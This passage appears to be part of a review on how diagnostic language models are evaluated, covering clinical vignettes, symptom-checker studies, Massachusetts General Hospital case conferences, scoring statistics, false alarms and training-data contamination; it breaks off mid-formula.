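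Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that had not written any of the lists, scored the diagnoses. Across the lists from GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2, the median perplexity was 43.3 for diagnoses that physicians had accepted as correct and 133.3 for the rest. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis had lower perplexity than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In 88 to 91% of lists, the correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than the average of the incorrect ones. That is an easy test, because a few bizarre entries with enormous perplexities pull the average up. The correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than every incorrect one in only about a quarter of lists, compared with the one in ten expected by chance. But GPT-4 had already put the correct diagnosis first in 214 of the 340 lists that contained it (63%), so sorting its lists by perplexity would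 have made them considerably worse.

Perplexity also depends on things unrelated to the patient, such as how common the words in a disease's name are, how long the name is, and whether the case description already uses it. Hirosawa and colleagues adjusted for rough measures of these and still found that perplexity was associated with correctness. They left for future work a control that scores diagnoses against other patients' descriptions, which would show how much of the signal comes from the case and how much from the name. Some of the case reports may also have been in Qwen's training data. Hirosawa and colleagues conclude that the score is not good enough to rank or filter diagnoses by itself.

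## Written clinical vignettes

The reference diagnosis is less in doubt for a vignette, because the author usually picks the disease first and then describes a patient who has it. Vignettes are also cheap, and any number of doctors and models can answer the same one. Much of the research on language models relies on material like this. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies and found only 13 that checked a model against clinicians' assessments of real patients. Most of the rest used substitutes such as vignettes, exam questions or social media posts.

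### How a vignette is made

Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) reprint a typical vignette in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*. A 30-year-old man has had a painful, swollen right eye for a day. The description fits a stye, an infected gland in the eyelid, and a writer could easily have started from that diagnosis, adding findings that point to it, such as a tender red spot near the edge of the lower lid, and then negatives that argue against the alternatives. The lack of crusting argues against conjunctivitis, the lack of new soaps or creams against an allergic reaction, and the normal eyeball and vision against a deeper problem. The vignette leaves out details unrelated to the diagnosis, such as the man's job and any old injuries or recent colds.

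Some teams have different people write, review and classify the vignettes. For *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy*, general practitioners wrote 72 vignettes on three reproductive-health conditions, another experienced practitioner reviewed each one, and a separate panel that had not seen them before classified them. Such a panel can catch a case that seems clear only to someone who already knows the answer.

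Since everyone gets the same text, differences between answers can't come from differences between patients. Researchers can also change one fact in a vignette and leave the rest alone. In *Standardized "Malhotra-Wig Vignettes" for Research in India*, Malhotra and Wig (2004) write that vignettes avoid the ethical problems of watching real consultations, but they list external validity (whether results hold outside the test) as a particular difficulty.

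A real man with a stye might contradict himself about when it started, or have an allergy in his chart that nobody can explain. Working out what to ignore is part of diagnosis, and the writer of a vignette has already done it. The writer has also chosen what to examine and ask, such as where to press the eyelid and whether to ask about soap. *Online Symptom Checkers* (Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2022) points out that clinicians answering a vignette can't ask further questions, examine the patient or pick up non-verbal cues. This removes some of a doctor's advantages over a text-only language model, which couldn't have examined the eyelid anyway but is given the result.

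### Choosing an answer and producing one

A vignette can end with a multiple-choice question that has one right answer, an instruction to select every option that applies, or an open question about what is wrong with the patient.

To name a disease unprompted, a doctor or model has to think of it and then judge whether it fits. A multiple-choice question removes the first step, because its options are already a differential. A doctor who would never have thought of a torn aorta may recognise it immediately when it is listed. Multiple-choice questions are therefore a poor test of whether a model can generate a differential.

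Multiple-choice questions also reward guessing. Suppose a model could name the right disease unprompted in 60% of cases. With five options, guessing blindly on the rest would raise its score to 68% (0.6 + 0.4 × 1/5). If it could always rule out three of the wrong options, guessing between the remaining two would raise its score to 80%.

Guessing is almost useless on select-all questions, because eight options allow 255 different selections. But these questions still list the candidate diagnoses, so only the open-ended format tests whether the model can produce them.

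Studies often change the cases along with the answer format, which makes it hard to say how much the format matters for current models. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (Sarvari and Al-fagih, 2025) describes one such study, by Shieh and colleagues. GPT-4 was 87.2% accurate on 109 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, but its shortlist contained the diagnosis in only 75% of 63 published case reports. The case reports required open-ended answers and were also harder, so the 12-point drop can't be attributed to either difference alone. Testing the same vignettes with and without the answer options would better isolate the effect of format.

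### Do vignettes predict what doctors do?

Researchers first asked this question about doctors. In *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction*, Peabody and colleagues (2000) sent trained actors (standardized patients) unannounced to 20 physicians at two US Veterans Affairs medical centres. Each physician saw eight cases, covering four common outpatient conditions, and also answered matching vignettes. The researchers scored the actors' reports, the vignette answers and the medical records by the same criteria, counting the share of recommended steps that the physician had taken.

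The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2004) reported a larger study at four sites. *An evaluation of Vignettes for predicting variation* (2004) applied the same design to preventive care, with 71 physicians and 480 visits.

| Average score | Actors' reports | Vignettes | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peabody and colleagues | 76.2% | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| UCSF | 73% | 68% | 63% |
| *An evaluation of Vignettes for predicting variation* | 57% | 54% | 46% |

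In all three studies, vignettes came closer than medical records to what the actors saw, probably because doctors don't write down everything they do. In the preventive-care study, quality ranged from 40% to 67% across sites, and vignettes predicted those differences about as well as the actors did.

These are averages over groups, however. If one doctor scored 90% with actors and 60% on vignettes, and a colleague did the reverse, the averages would match but the vignettes would rank the two doctors in the wrong order. Peabody and colleagues accordingly recommend the method for groups of physicians. *Surveys in clinical research* notes that most of the evidence for vignettes as a measure of clinicians' performance comes from low-risk conditions, so it is weak evidence for their use with dangerous ones such as a torn aorta.

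Other studies found a large gap between how providers handle vignettes and how they treat patients, which researchers call the know-do gap. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017) sent actors posing as patients with classic symptoms of tuberculosis to village clinics, township health centres and county hospitals. Providers managed 41% of 274 visits correctly, by a lenient standard that accepted a referral, a chest X-ray or a sputum test. When the same case was presented as a vignette, the rate of correct management was 45 percentage points higher and the rate of antibiotic prescription was 24 points lower. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports an even larger difference in Delhi, where the share of providers choosing X-rays or sputum tests was 62 points higher in vignettes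 than with actors.

Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments*, compared how individual providers in seven Chinese cities handled interactive cases on a phone or computer with how they handled unannounced visits from actors posing as patients. Agreement between a provider's diagnoses in the two settings was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.32, and there was no agreement for laboratory and imaging tests. The software may explain some of the disagreement, because providers had to search for keywords to ask a question. Only 80 of the 268 providers whom actors had visited took part.

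The two groups of studies can both be right, because a vignette measures what a doctor knows, while how much of that knowledge the doctor uses with patients depends on the clinic. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* reaches a similar conclusion.

Little of this evidence applies to language models. A full waiting room or a clinic's income from drug sales doesn't lead a model to skip an X-ray, so there is no reason to expect the human know-do gap in the same form. A model's main problem is likely to be incomplete input, because in practice it relies on what a patient types or a nurse records, which may leave out a fact the diagnosis depends on.

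In the older studies, doctors typically worked through vignettes in stages and had to say what they would ask, examine and order before learning more. Many vignettes for language models provide all the findings at once. A high score on those shows that a model can interpret findings, but the older studies don't support the claim that it would have gathered them.

### The 45 symptom-checker vignettes

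The set that includes the man with the swollen eye comes from Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*. Symptom checkers are websites and apps that suggest diagnoses to the public and advise on how urgently to seek care. The researchers tested 23 of them on 45 vignettes, divided equally among emergencies, cases needing ordinary medical care and cases suitable for self-care. The programs listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and in their top 20 in 58%. In a later comparison by the same group, summarised in *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, physicians did much better, putting the right diagnosis first 72.1% of the time.

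Other researchers reused the set for years, often after revising it. For *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, two physicians added details the apps might ask for, such as the severity of pain. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* dropped three cases because they had no single distinct diagnosis and another twelve because they had no examination or test results.

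Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, collect the objections to this approach. The cases are unusually clear, and clinicians wrote them with knowledge that a patient at home wouldn't have. Some describe problems that people would rarely look up, such as recurring mouth ulcers. A third of the cases are emergencies, which is an implausibly high share for people who consult a symptom checker. Studies also differ in who decides the right answer, from panels of physicians to the researchers themselves.

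Kopka, Napierala and colleagues tested whether this matters, using 45 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms to volunteer physicians. They chose posts to match the mix of complaints that people enter into symptom checkers, and left the wording almost unchanged. Two physicians set the correct level of urgency for each post. Five language models (GPT-4, Llama 2, PaLM 2, Pi and Claude 2) then judged the urgency of both the old cases and the Reddit posts.

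The models' average accuracy rose from 57.8% on the old vignettes to 67.6% on the new ones. It would be natural to conclude that they found real patients' descriptions easier, but the breakdown suggests otherwise. (The numbers of new vignettes at each level follow from the published percentages.)

| Correct level of urgency | Old vignettes | Models' accuracy | New vignettes | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
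| Emergency | 15 | 66.7% | 2 | 50.0% |
| Non-emergency | 15 | 88.0% | 30 | 95.3% |
| Self-care | 15 | 18.7% | 13 | 6.2% |
| All | 45 | 57.8% | 45 | 67.6% |

The models tended to advise everyone to see a doctor, and the new set had twice as many patients for whom that was right. With their old accuracy at each level and the new case mix, the models would have scored 67.0%, so the change in case mix explains almost all of the improvement.

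The models' ranking also changed. Llama 2 rose from last place to second, and Claude 2 fell from third place to last. Kopka and colleagues take this as a reason to stop using one fixed set of vignettes for everything. Their general point is sound, but the change in ranking is weak evidence for it because, judging by the published scores, the best model got only about three more of the 45 new vignettes right than the worst.

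This experiment concerned urgency rather than diagnosis, and the models date from 2023. But the effect of case mix is arithmetic, so it would also apply to differential diagnosis. A set with many rare diseases will favour a model that is good at diagnosing them, even if few of the model's users have such diseases.

A symptom checker's results depend on who enters the vignette and answers the app's questions. When two students entered the same new vignettes into the same apps, the share of errors on the side of caution was 52.5% for one and 74.0% for the other. Language models mostly avoid this problem because a researcher can paste in the full text. But a model may give different answers to identical text, and Kopka and Feufel list how to handle this as an open question.

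Identifying which vignettes are worth keeping has also proved difficult. Kopka and Feufel (2024), in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, looked for cases that separate good performers from poor ones. This worked for laypeople and symptom checkers, but nine of the 45 cases were too hard for all five language models, and only six separated good models from poor ones. For many of the others, Kopka and Feufel could not calculate the statistic that measures this separation, because it requires some models to succeed where others fail.

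In the newest proposal, *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026) weight each vignette by the number of patients it represents. They started from 3.2 million assessments by Germany's medical on-call service, grouped a random sample of 50,000 into clusters of similar patients, and produced one vignette for each of the 514 clusters they kept, which covered 96.8% of the sample. A mistake on a vignette that represents 900 patients can then count thirty times as much as a mistake on one that represents 30. This weighting addresses the complaint about case mix better than earlier methods. But the data record urgency and place of care, not the final diagnosis, so they can't provide an answer key for a differential. The procedure also favoured complete answers, and the vignettes contained on average 4.3 more answered questions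 than the real assessments they were based on.

### Ten vignettes, six vignettes and 770 evaluations

There is no agreed size for a set of vignettes. *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* mentions evaluations with 3 to 400 cases. In their 2026 framework, Kopka and Feufel recommend at least 45, mainly because one person can manage that many.

Gjunkshi, Gjunkshi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes*, used ten. They took sample questions from the US licensing exam, removed the answer options, and asked four models for a diagnosis and a differential. Claude Sonnet 4 put the correct diagnosis first in all ten cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash in nine, GPT-4o-mini in eight and Llama 4 in six. (Llama 4 refused to answer one.)

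Claude Sonnet 4 scored ten out of ten but might still get other such questions wrong. If its true success rate were p, its chance of a perfect score would be p¹⁰. For p = 0.69 that is about 0.025, the usual cut-off for a 95% interval, so the interval runs from 69% to 100%. The same method gives 26% to 88% for Llama 4's six out of ten.

The two intervals overlap, but both models answered the same questions, so it is better to compare them case by case. They differed on four vignettes, and Claude Sonnet 4 was right on all four. If the models were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same model one time in eight, so even the gap between the best and worst models could be luck. Gjunkshi and colleagues sensibly ran no significance tests. They acknowledge that the sample was small and that the models might have been trained on the questions, which are free to download.

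Asking more models, or asking each one many times, doesn't solve this. Semigran and colleagues report a 95% interval of 31% to 37% around their 34%. A calculation that treats all 770 evaluations as independent gives the same range. They weren't independent, because about 17 symptom checkers answered each vignette, and one that misled the first program probably misled others. Statisticians call this clustering. The standard correction divides the number of responses by

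1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of responses per case and ρ measures how alike responses to the same case are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). Suppose ρ is 0.3. The divisor is then about 5.8, the 770 evaluations are worth about 132 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 26% to 42%. With ρ at 1, they would be worth 45, the number of vignettes.

The narrow interval is fair for these 45 vignettes, but the wider one better indicates how symptom checkers would do on other cases of the same kind. Similarly, the 16,254 responses that Rao and colleagues collected cover only 29 patients. Brodeur and colleagues used a baseline of 553 clinicians in one experiment, on estimating the probability of disease, but all the clinicians answered the same five cases.

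Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview on six unreleased vignettes from Berner's set, which an earlier trial had used with 50 generalist physicians. Each vignette included the history, examination and test results. Two physicians scored the model's diagnostic reasoning, and its median score was 97%. The median for physicians with conventional resources was 74%, based on 119 completed cases from 25 doctors.

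After allowing for the structure of the data, Brodeur and colleagues estimated the difference at 20.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 40.9. The results are compatible with anything from practically no advantage to a very large one.

The reason is that o1-preview answered each case only once. The uncertainty in a difference between two averages depends roughly on the square root of 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of responses on each side. Here the sum is 1/6 + 1/119, and nearly all of it comes from the model's six answers. Even an unlimited number of extra doctors would have narrowed the interval by only 2 or 3%. Running o1-preview several times on each case would have narrowed it more, but the answers would still have concerned the same six patients. Four times as many cases would have roughly halved the interval and given readers some information about new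 patients.

Brodeur and colleagues describe the two performances as comparable, but the experiment doesn't show that they are equal. The best single estimate is a 20-point lead for the model, though the results can't rule out a true lead close to zero. The physicians' scores also came from the earlier trial, and the two raters agreed only moderately on o1-preview's total scores (kappa 0.42).

### Experiments and safety checks

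Vignettes are most useful for testing how individual details affect a model's diagnoses, rather than for representing the average patient. For example, if a vignette describes a woman with chest pain, a swollen calf and a recent long flight, a researcher can remove the flight, the swollen calf, or both, and see when pulmonary embolism drops off the model's list. Hospital records don't allow this comparison because no two patients differ in exactly one respect. Researchers can also assign the versions at random, which lets them conclude that removing the flight caused the change.

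In such experiments, researchers need to check the answer key, because changing a detail of the case can change the correct diagnosis. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues give the example of chest pain and shortness of breath, which most likely mean a heart attack at 85 and a panic attack at 20. A model that changes its list when only the age changes may therefore be right. They still recommend constructed cases for questions of this sort, such as whether a program still solves a case after researchers add an unrelated symptom.

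The other good use of vignettes is for safety checks. If one chest-pain patient in a thousand had a torn aorta, finding 50 such patients would take about 50,000 records, and doctors would have missed the diagnosis in some of the 50. A few physicians could write 50 vignettes fairly quickly. They can also base vignettes on known serious errors. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used vignettes based on real patients whose incorrect triage had been serious enough to reach the regulators. The symptom checker tested was accurate in 91% of these cases and safe in 94%.

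Failures in a check like this are more informative than passes. A model that misses a torn aorta when the text lists every classic sign is unlikely to do better with a hurried note that mentions half of them. A pass on tidy text is much weaker evidence, especially when there are few cases. By the same calculation as for Claude Sonnet 4, a model that catches the danger in all ten vignettes could still miss it in up to 31% of similar ones, or up to 6% if it catches the danger in all of sixty.

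## Published case reports and clinicopathological conferences

A case report describes a real patient, so its author doesn't have to imagine which findings go together. Since the 1950s, researchers have tested diagnostic machines on one series in particular, the clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) of the Massachusetts General Hospital.

### From a conference to a test

The physician Richard Cabot started the series in 1923. *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) collects all 7,102 cases published up to February 2025 and describes how a conference works. An expert who usually had no part in the patient's care receives a written presentation of the case, which stops before the tests that established the diagnosis. The expert discusses the possible diagnoses in front of colleagues and later writes up the argument for the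 journal. In print, the remaining tests and the final diagnosis follow the expert's discussion.

This order makes a CPC easy to turn into a test. Researchers cut the text just before the expert's discussion, give the first part to a model, ask for a ranked list of diagnoses and compare it with the published diagnosis. Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman did this with GPT-4 in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge* (2023). They used seven cases from 2023 to refine their instructions, which explained how a conference works and asked for diagnoses in order of probability. Then they took 80 cases from 2021 and 2022, dropped four that posed no diagnostic puzzle and six that were too long for a single chat, and ran each of the other 70 in a new chat.

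Studies differ in how much of the case they give the model. McDuff and colleagues gave AMIE only the history of the illness, typically about 1,000 words, while their clinicians also saw the images and the tables of laboratory results. Kanjee and colleagues say their procedure left important information out of some cases. When Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 only the images and tables from 356 cases, its ten suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 40% of them. A text-only score may therefore understate what a model could do with the whole case.

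### Results from GPT-4 to o3

GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in 27 of the 70 cases (39%) and included it somewhere in its list in 45 (64%). That was not obviously better than older software. Kanjee and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation in which two diagnostic programs found the correct diagnosis in 58% to 68% of clinicopathological conferences, although that study scored each list only as useful or not, which is probably a more lenient standard.

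*Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 75 of the hospital's cases, four times each. GPT-3.5 listed about 30 different diagnoses per case, twice as many as GPT-4, but included the correct one in only 48% of cases, compared with 68% for GPT-4. Its diagnoses were also less specific. For a patient with diabetes caused by the cancer drug pembrolizumab, GPT-4 gave that exact diagnosis, while GPT-3.5 suggested side effects of cancer treatment.

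McDuff and colleagues tested AMIE on 302 cases published between 2013 and 2023. It put the correct diagnosis first in 29.2% of cases and among its ten suggestions in 59.1%. The same figures appear in their 2023 preprint, so the model was already well over a year old when the *Nature* paper came out in 2025. AMIE did worse in paediatrics (45.5%) than in internal medicine (61.6%), but with only 33 paediatric cases the difference could be chance. On the 70 cases that Kanjee and colleagues had used, AMIE included the correct diagnosis more often than GPT-4, but GPT-4 put it first slightly more often. The instructions may partly explain this, because AMIE was told to give at least ten diagnoses and "many unique possibilities".

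Brodeur and colleagues adapted the instructions from the GPT-4 study and ran o1-preview on all 143 diagnostic cases from 2021 to September 2024. On the 70 cases that both models were tested on, o1-preview did better than GPT-4 on 17, worse on 5 and equally well on 48. When asked which test to order next, o1-preview chose correctly in 87.5% of cases. For a patient with low phosphate and multiple fractures, it suggested measuring the hormone FGF23 and using a specialised PET scan to look for a tumour producing the hormone, as the patient's doctors had done.

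For CPC-Bench, a public benchmark of ten tasks, Buckley and colleagues used the 377 cases since 2015 that included an expert differential. They used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each list contained the published diagnosis.

| Model and study | CPCs | Correct diagnosis first | Anywhere on the list | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Kanjee and colleagues | 70 (2021–22) | 39% | 64% | Physicians |
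| AMIE, McDuff and colleagues | 302 (2013–23) | 29% | 59% | Med-PaLM 2 |
| o1-preview, Brodeur and colleagues | 143 (2021–24) | 52% | 78% | Physicians |
| o3, Buckley and colleagues | 377 (2015–25) | 60% | 84% | GPT-4.1 |

The rows differ in their cases, instructions and graders, so they show the overall trend better than the size of any one change. CPC-Bench compares models more fairly because it gives them all the same cases and the same judge. Its top-10 accuracy figures were 78% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69% for Claude 4.0 Sonnet, 58% for Llama 3.1 405B and 44% for GPT-3.5. Many of the cases were online before developers trained these models, so the models may have memorised some of them.

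Ordinary case reports seem to be easier than CPCs. In *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's test performance and clinical diagnostic accuracy*, Shieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in 33 of 63 published reports (52%), close to the 54.6% that Hirosawa and colleagues found on 392 others. GPT-4 scored 39% on CPCs. Shieh and colleagues had looked for reports on topics from the US licensing exam, so their cases were probably more familiar than the average CPC. A score on "published case reports" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reports were used.

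### Three figures from one experiment

o1-preview's answers to the 143 cases fall into four groups. In about 74 cases the correct diagnosis came first, and in about 38 it was further down the list. In 28 the list had no exact match but included something very close or potentially helpful. In the remaining three, it had nothing of use. Adding the groups up in order gives 52%, 78.3% and 97.9%.

Depending on the figure used, a journalist could accurately report that the AI gets about half of hard cases right, that it finds the diagnosis in nearly four out of five, or that it almost always points doctors in a useful direction. The 95% intervals (44 to 61%, 70.7 to 84.8% and 94.0 to 99.6%) don't overlap, so the choice of scoring rule matters more here than chance variation in which cases the journal published.

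The 52% is the relevant figure if somebody will act on the first answer, such as a patient at home with nobody to ask. If a doctor will read the whole list and can test for each condition on it, 78.3% is more relevant. The 97.9% applies only if the doctor can get from a related suggestion to the right disease, which no doctor in this experiment had to do. The graders already knew the final diagnosis when they decided which suggestions might have helped, but a doctor who doesn't know it can't tell which of eight suggestions would help.

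Even a "very close" diagnosis can be dangerous to act on. One patient in the GPT-4 study had heart muscle inflammation caused by the bacterium *Listeria*. GPT-4 listed Lyme disease of the heart first, then nine other conditions, none of them a *Listeria* infection, and the physicians gave the list a Bond score of 4. Doctors often treat serious Lyme disease of the heart with ceftriaxone, an antibiotic that doesn't work against *Listeria*. Six lists like this one account for the difference between GPT-4's 64% in the original study and the 72.9% that Brodeur and colleagues report for the same lists.

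A model can also name the right disease without suggesting adequate treatment. Sarvari and Al-fagih describe a study of ten cases from the same journal. GPT-4 identified the final diagnosis in eight but failed to suggest adequate treatment in seven.

### How a patient gets into the case records

Editors choose cases that will teach their readers something. Buckley and colleagues count 4,009 different diagnoses among the 7,102 conferences, so each has appeared fewer than two times in a century on average. They describe the series as biased towards rare diseases and unusual presentations of common ones. Doctors teach students to consider common diseases first, which is good advice in a clinic but not for these conferences. Kanjee and colleagues also gave the model a hint by explaining the conference format in their instructions, and McDuff and colleagues did so by telling AMIE that the case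 was "complicated". A model that responds to such hints by favouring rare diseases will score higher on conference cases, but the same habit would do harm in general practice. Running the cases with and without the hint would show how much it affects the scores.

Every published case also has a solution. Patients who were never diagnosed don't appear, including those who recovered before anyone ordered the decisive test. McDuff and colleagues say that the cases contain enough clues for a specialist to reason towards the answer. In practice, the right response is sometimes to say that the findings don't yet suggest a diagnosis and ask the patient to come back in a week. CPC scoring doesn't credit that response or penalize a confident wrong guess.

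Hindsight can also shape a case presentation, because the people who prepare it can know the diagnosis when they decide which of the patient's many results to include. The expert discussant is not supposed to know it. McDuff and colleagues point out that nobody could write such a concise, complete and coherent account when a patient first arrives.

Buckley and colleagues measured how much the models depend on this preparation. They divided each presentation into the events of the illness, such as the months at home before admission or an earlier hospital stay, and gave the models one event at a time. After the first event, o3's list included the correct diagnosis in 27% of cases and GPT-4o's in 24%. By the fifth event, o3 had gained 29 percentage points and GPT-4o 15. The two models thus performed about equally well with little information, and most of o3's advantage came from combining findings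 that somebody else had already collected. Combining findings is a real skill, but a doctor seeing a new patient has to collect them first.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed normal findings, such as a statement that the patient had no swollen lymph nodes. These findings are in the text only because someone thought to check for them. Without them, the models put the correct diagnosis first about 4 to 5% less often. This modest drop suggests that the models don't rely heavily on this kind of clue. However, the researchers left in the abnormal findings, which whoever wrote up the case had also selected.

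### False alarms

Every patient in a CPC turns out to be ill, so a model that suggests a serious disease for every patient will never be wrong to do so. GPT-4's lists for the 70 cases averaged nine diagnoses, or about 630 in total, and only the 45 that were the final diagnosis counted towards its score.

Bayes' rule shows how much false alarms can matter. Suppose a model flags a certain disease with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the patients who have it, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of the others alone. The probability that a flagged patient has the disease is

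(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of all patients who have it.

| Among 10,000 patients | Prevalence 90% | Prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 9,000 | 10 |
| Have it and get a flag | 8,100 | 9 |
| Don't have it but get a flag | 100 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98.8% | 0.9% |

The model is equally accurate in both columns, but at 90% prevalence a flag is almost certainly right, while at 0.1% more than 99 in 100 flags are false alarms. If a flag means "this patient has something serious or unusual", prevalence in a set of CPCs is even higher than in the left-hand column, because nearly every patient qualifies. Prevalence in a general practice is much closer to that in the right-hand column.

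CPCs give a rough estimate of such a flag's sensitivity, probably an optimistic one because the cases are so well described. They can't give its specificity, because the series includes no patients without the disease. Adding a few dozen healthy people wouldn't be enough. For half of the flags to be right at 0.1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.9%, or one false alarm for every 1,100 people without the disease. Checking that would take thousands of ordinary patients.

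Some newer tests include people with nothing serious wrong. Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, which the company runs itself, tests each model on 900 cases, some serious and some benign. A model loses 7 points for missing a serious case completely and 1 point for escalating a benign one. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, but its lead over four other models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, is within the margin of error.

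Unlike a CPC, this scoring can penalise an alarmist model. But the leaderboard gives serious and benign cases equal weight, as if half of all patients were seriously ill. With those weights, a model that escalated everyone, and always named the right danger in the serious cases, would lose an average of 0.5 points per case, while one that escalated nobody would lose 3.5. If only one patient in a thousand were seriously ill, the first model would lose 0.999 points per case and the second 0.007. The model that escalated nobody would then score far better despite being useless, so both the penalties and the case mix have to suit the setting where doctors would use the system.

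### Are CPCs still hard enough?

Researchers have good reason to keep using CPCs, because pathology confirms most of the answers. One exception, among the 70 patients in the GPT-4 study, had brain inflammation due to Behçet disease, which no single test can prove. Researchers also don't present CPCs as a measure of general ability. McDuff and colleagues write that CPC performance "in no way reflects a broader measure of competence" in a physician's duties.

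The series also allows comparisons over time, since researchers tested INTERNIST-1 on it in 1982 and o3 in 2025, but the cases have changed. Infections made up 56% of the most common diagnoses in the 1920s and none of them in the 1950s, when cancers made up 68%. The difficulty seems to have changed too. Buckley and colleagues compared the experts' diagnoses with the published answers in 5,673 cases and found that the experts were right in 62% of cases from the 1940s, 82% from the 1970s and 86% from the 2000s and 2010s. Raw scores on cases from 1969 and 2021 are therefore not comparable. It is better to compare each model with the experts who discussed the same cases, and better still to test all the models on one set of cases.

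On the cases from the 2000s and 2010s, o3 scored 87%, about the same as the experts. This is much closer to o3's top-10 accuracy on recent cases (84%) than to its top-1 accuracy (60%), so the researchers probably gave it credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere on its list. If they accepted only one answer from each expert, the experts had the harder task. But a few discussants already knew the final diagnosis, which would have raised the experts' score.

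One way to make the cases harder is to ask for more than a list of diagnoses. Buckley and colleagues built Dr. CaBot, a system based on o3 that searches the medical literature and writes a full discussion in the style of a CPC expert, or presents it as a narrated slide show. Five blinded physicians compared its written discussions with the published ones for 27 recent cases. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 trials, where guessing would have given about 31, so they could evidently tell the texts apart but misjudged which was which. One of them doubted that a physician-written discussion was a physician's work because it was so wordy and hard to follow. They also rated Dr. CaBot's discussions higher for overall quality, justification, citations and engagement. These ratings show that it writes persuasively, but a persuasive argument for the wrong diagnosis could be worse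 for a patient than a bare list.

For years the strongest practical argument for CPCs was that they were hard enough to separate good systems from bad ones. CPC-Bench still separates GPT-3.5 from o3 by 40 points, but Buckley and colleagues describe top-10 accuracy as approaching saturation. o3 missed the diagnosis in about 60 of the 377 cases. The researchers used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and it disagreed with physicians on 14% of the 1,467 lists they checked. At that rate physicians would reverse about 53 of the 377 verdicts, nearly as many as o3's misses. A model that scored 90% would be ahead of o3 by only about 23 cases, and someone would have to read those lists to tell whether it was better at diagnosis or had benefited from chance in the judging. o3 came out in April 2025, and the models on Cortico Health's leaderboard are several generations newer.

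Top-1 accuracy leaves more room for improvement, with o3 at 60%, but its ceiling is unknown. The text stops before the decisive test, so even a perfect diagnostician would sometimes rank another disease first. The version that reveals one event at a time leaves the most room, because o3 started at 27%, and it is also closer to what a doctor faces. Benchmarks such as SDBench go further by making the model request each finding. The standard CPC test can no longer do much to rank the best models, but it can still expose a weak one, since a new system that listed the diagnosis in only 60% of cases would be well behind o3.

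## Data contamination

o1-preview scored 78.3% on 143 CPCs, but about three-quarters of them were published before its training data ended, so it may have been trained on some of them, including the answers. Outsiders can rarely check this directly because most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

### Four ways to have the answer

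One of those 143 patients had the *Erysipelothrix* infection. A model could arrive at that diagnosis in four ways.

- It has read the case itself and remembers how it ended. The journal keeps its cases behind a paywall, but Nori and colleagues consider it possible that some models trained on them anyway.
- It has read a summary, a forum thread or a later article about the case. It couldn't recite a sentence of the original, but the opening details bring the answer to mind.
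- It has read about other people with the same infection and has learned what the disease looks like and who catches it.
- It searches the web during the test and finds the published answer.

Learning from other patients, as doctors do, is legitimate because it helps in diagnosing the next person who has the infection. The other three routes are contamination because remembering or looking up one published answer doesn't help with that next person.

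Removing the original cases from the training data would not remove every trace of them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how people copy test questions into forums, code repositories and new datasets, and how a model can also learn them by training on another model's output.

For very rare diseases, legitimate knowledge is hard to distinguish from contamination. If the medical literature contains only a handful of cases of a disease, a textbook's description of it may draw on the same case used in the test.

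### Before and after the cutoff

The most common check compares a model's accuracy on cases published before and after the training cutoff that its developer gives. The model can't have memorised cases that didn't exist when it was trained, so a much lower score on the newer cases is a warning sign of contamination.

Brodeur and colleagues report that o1-preview's list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of CPCs from before its cutoff and 73.5% of those from after it, which was not a significant difference (P = 0.59). The percentages fit 87 correct out of 109 older cases and 25 out of 34 newer ones, which add up to the overall 112 out of 143. A chi-squared test on those counts, with the usual correction for small samples, also gives P = 0.59.

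A P value of 0.59 means that if o1-preview were equally good at both groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large 59% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is no gap. A 95% interval is more helpful:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

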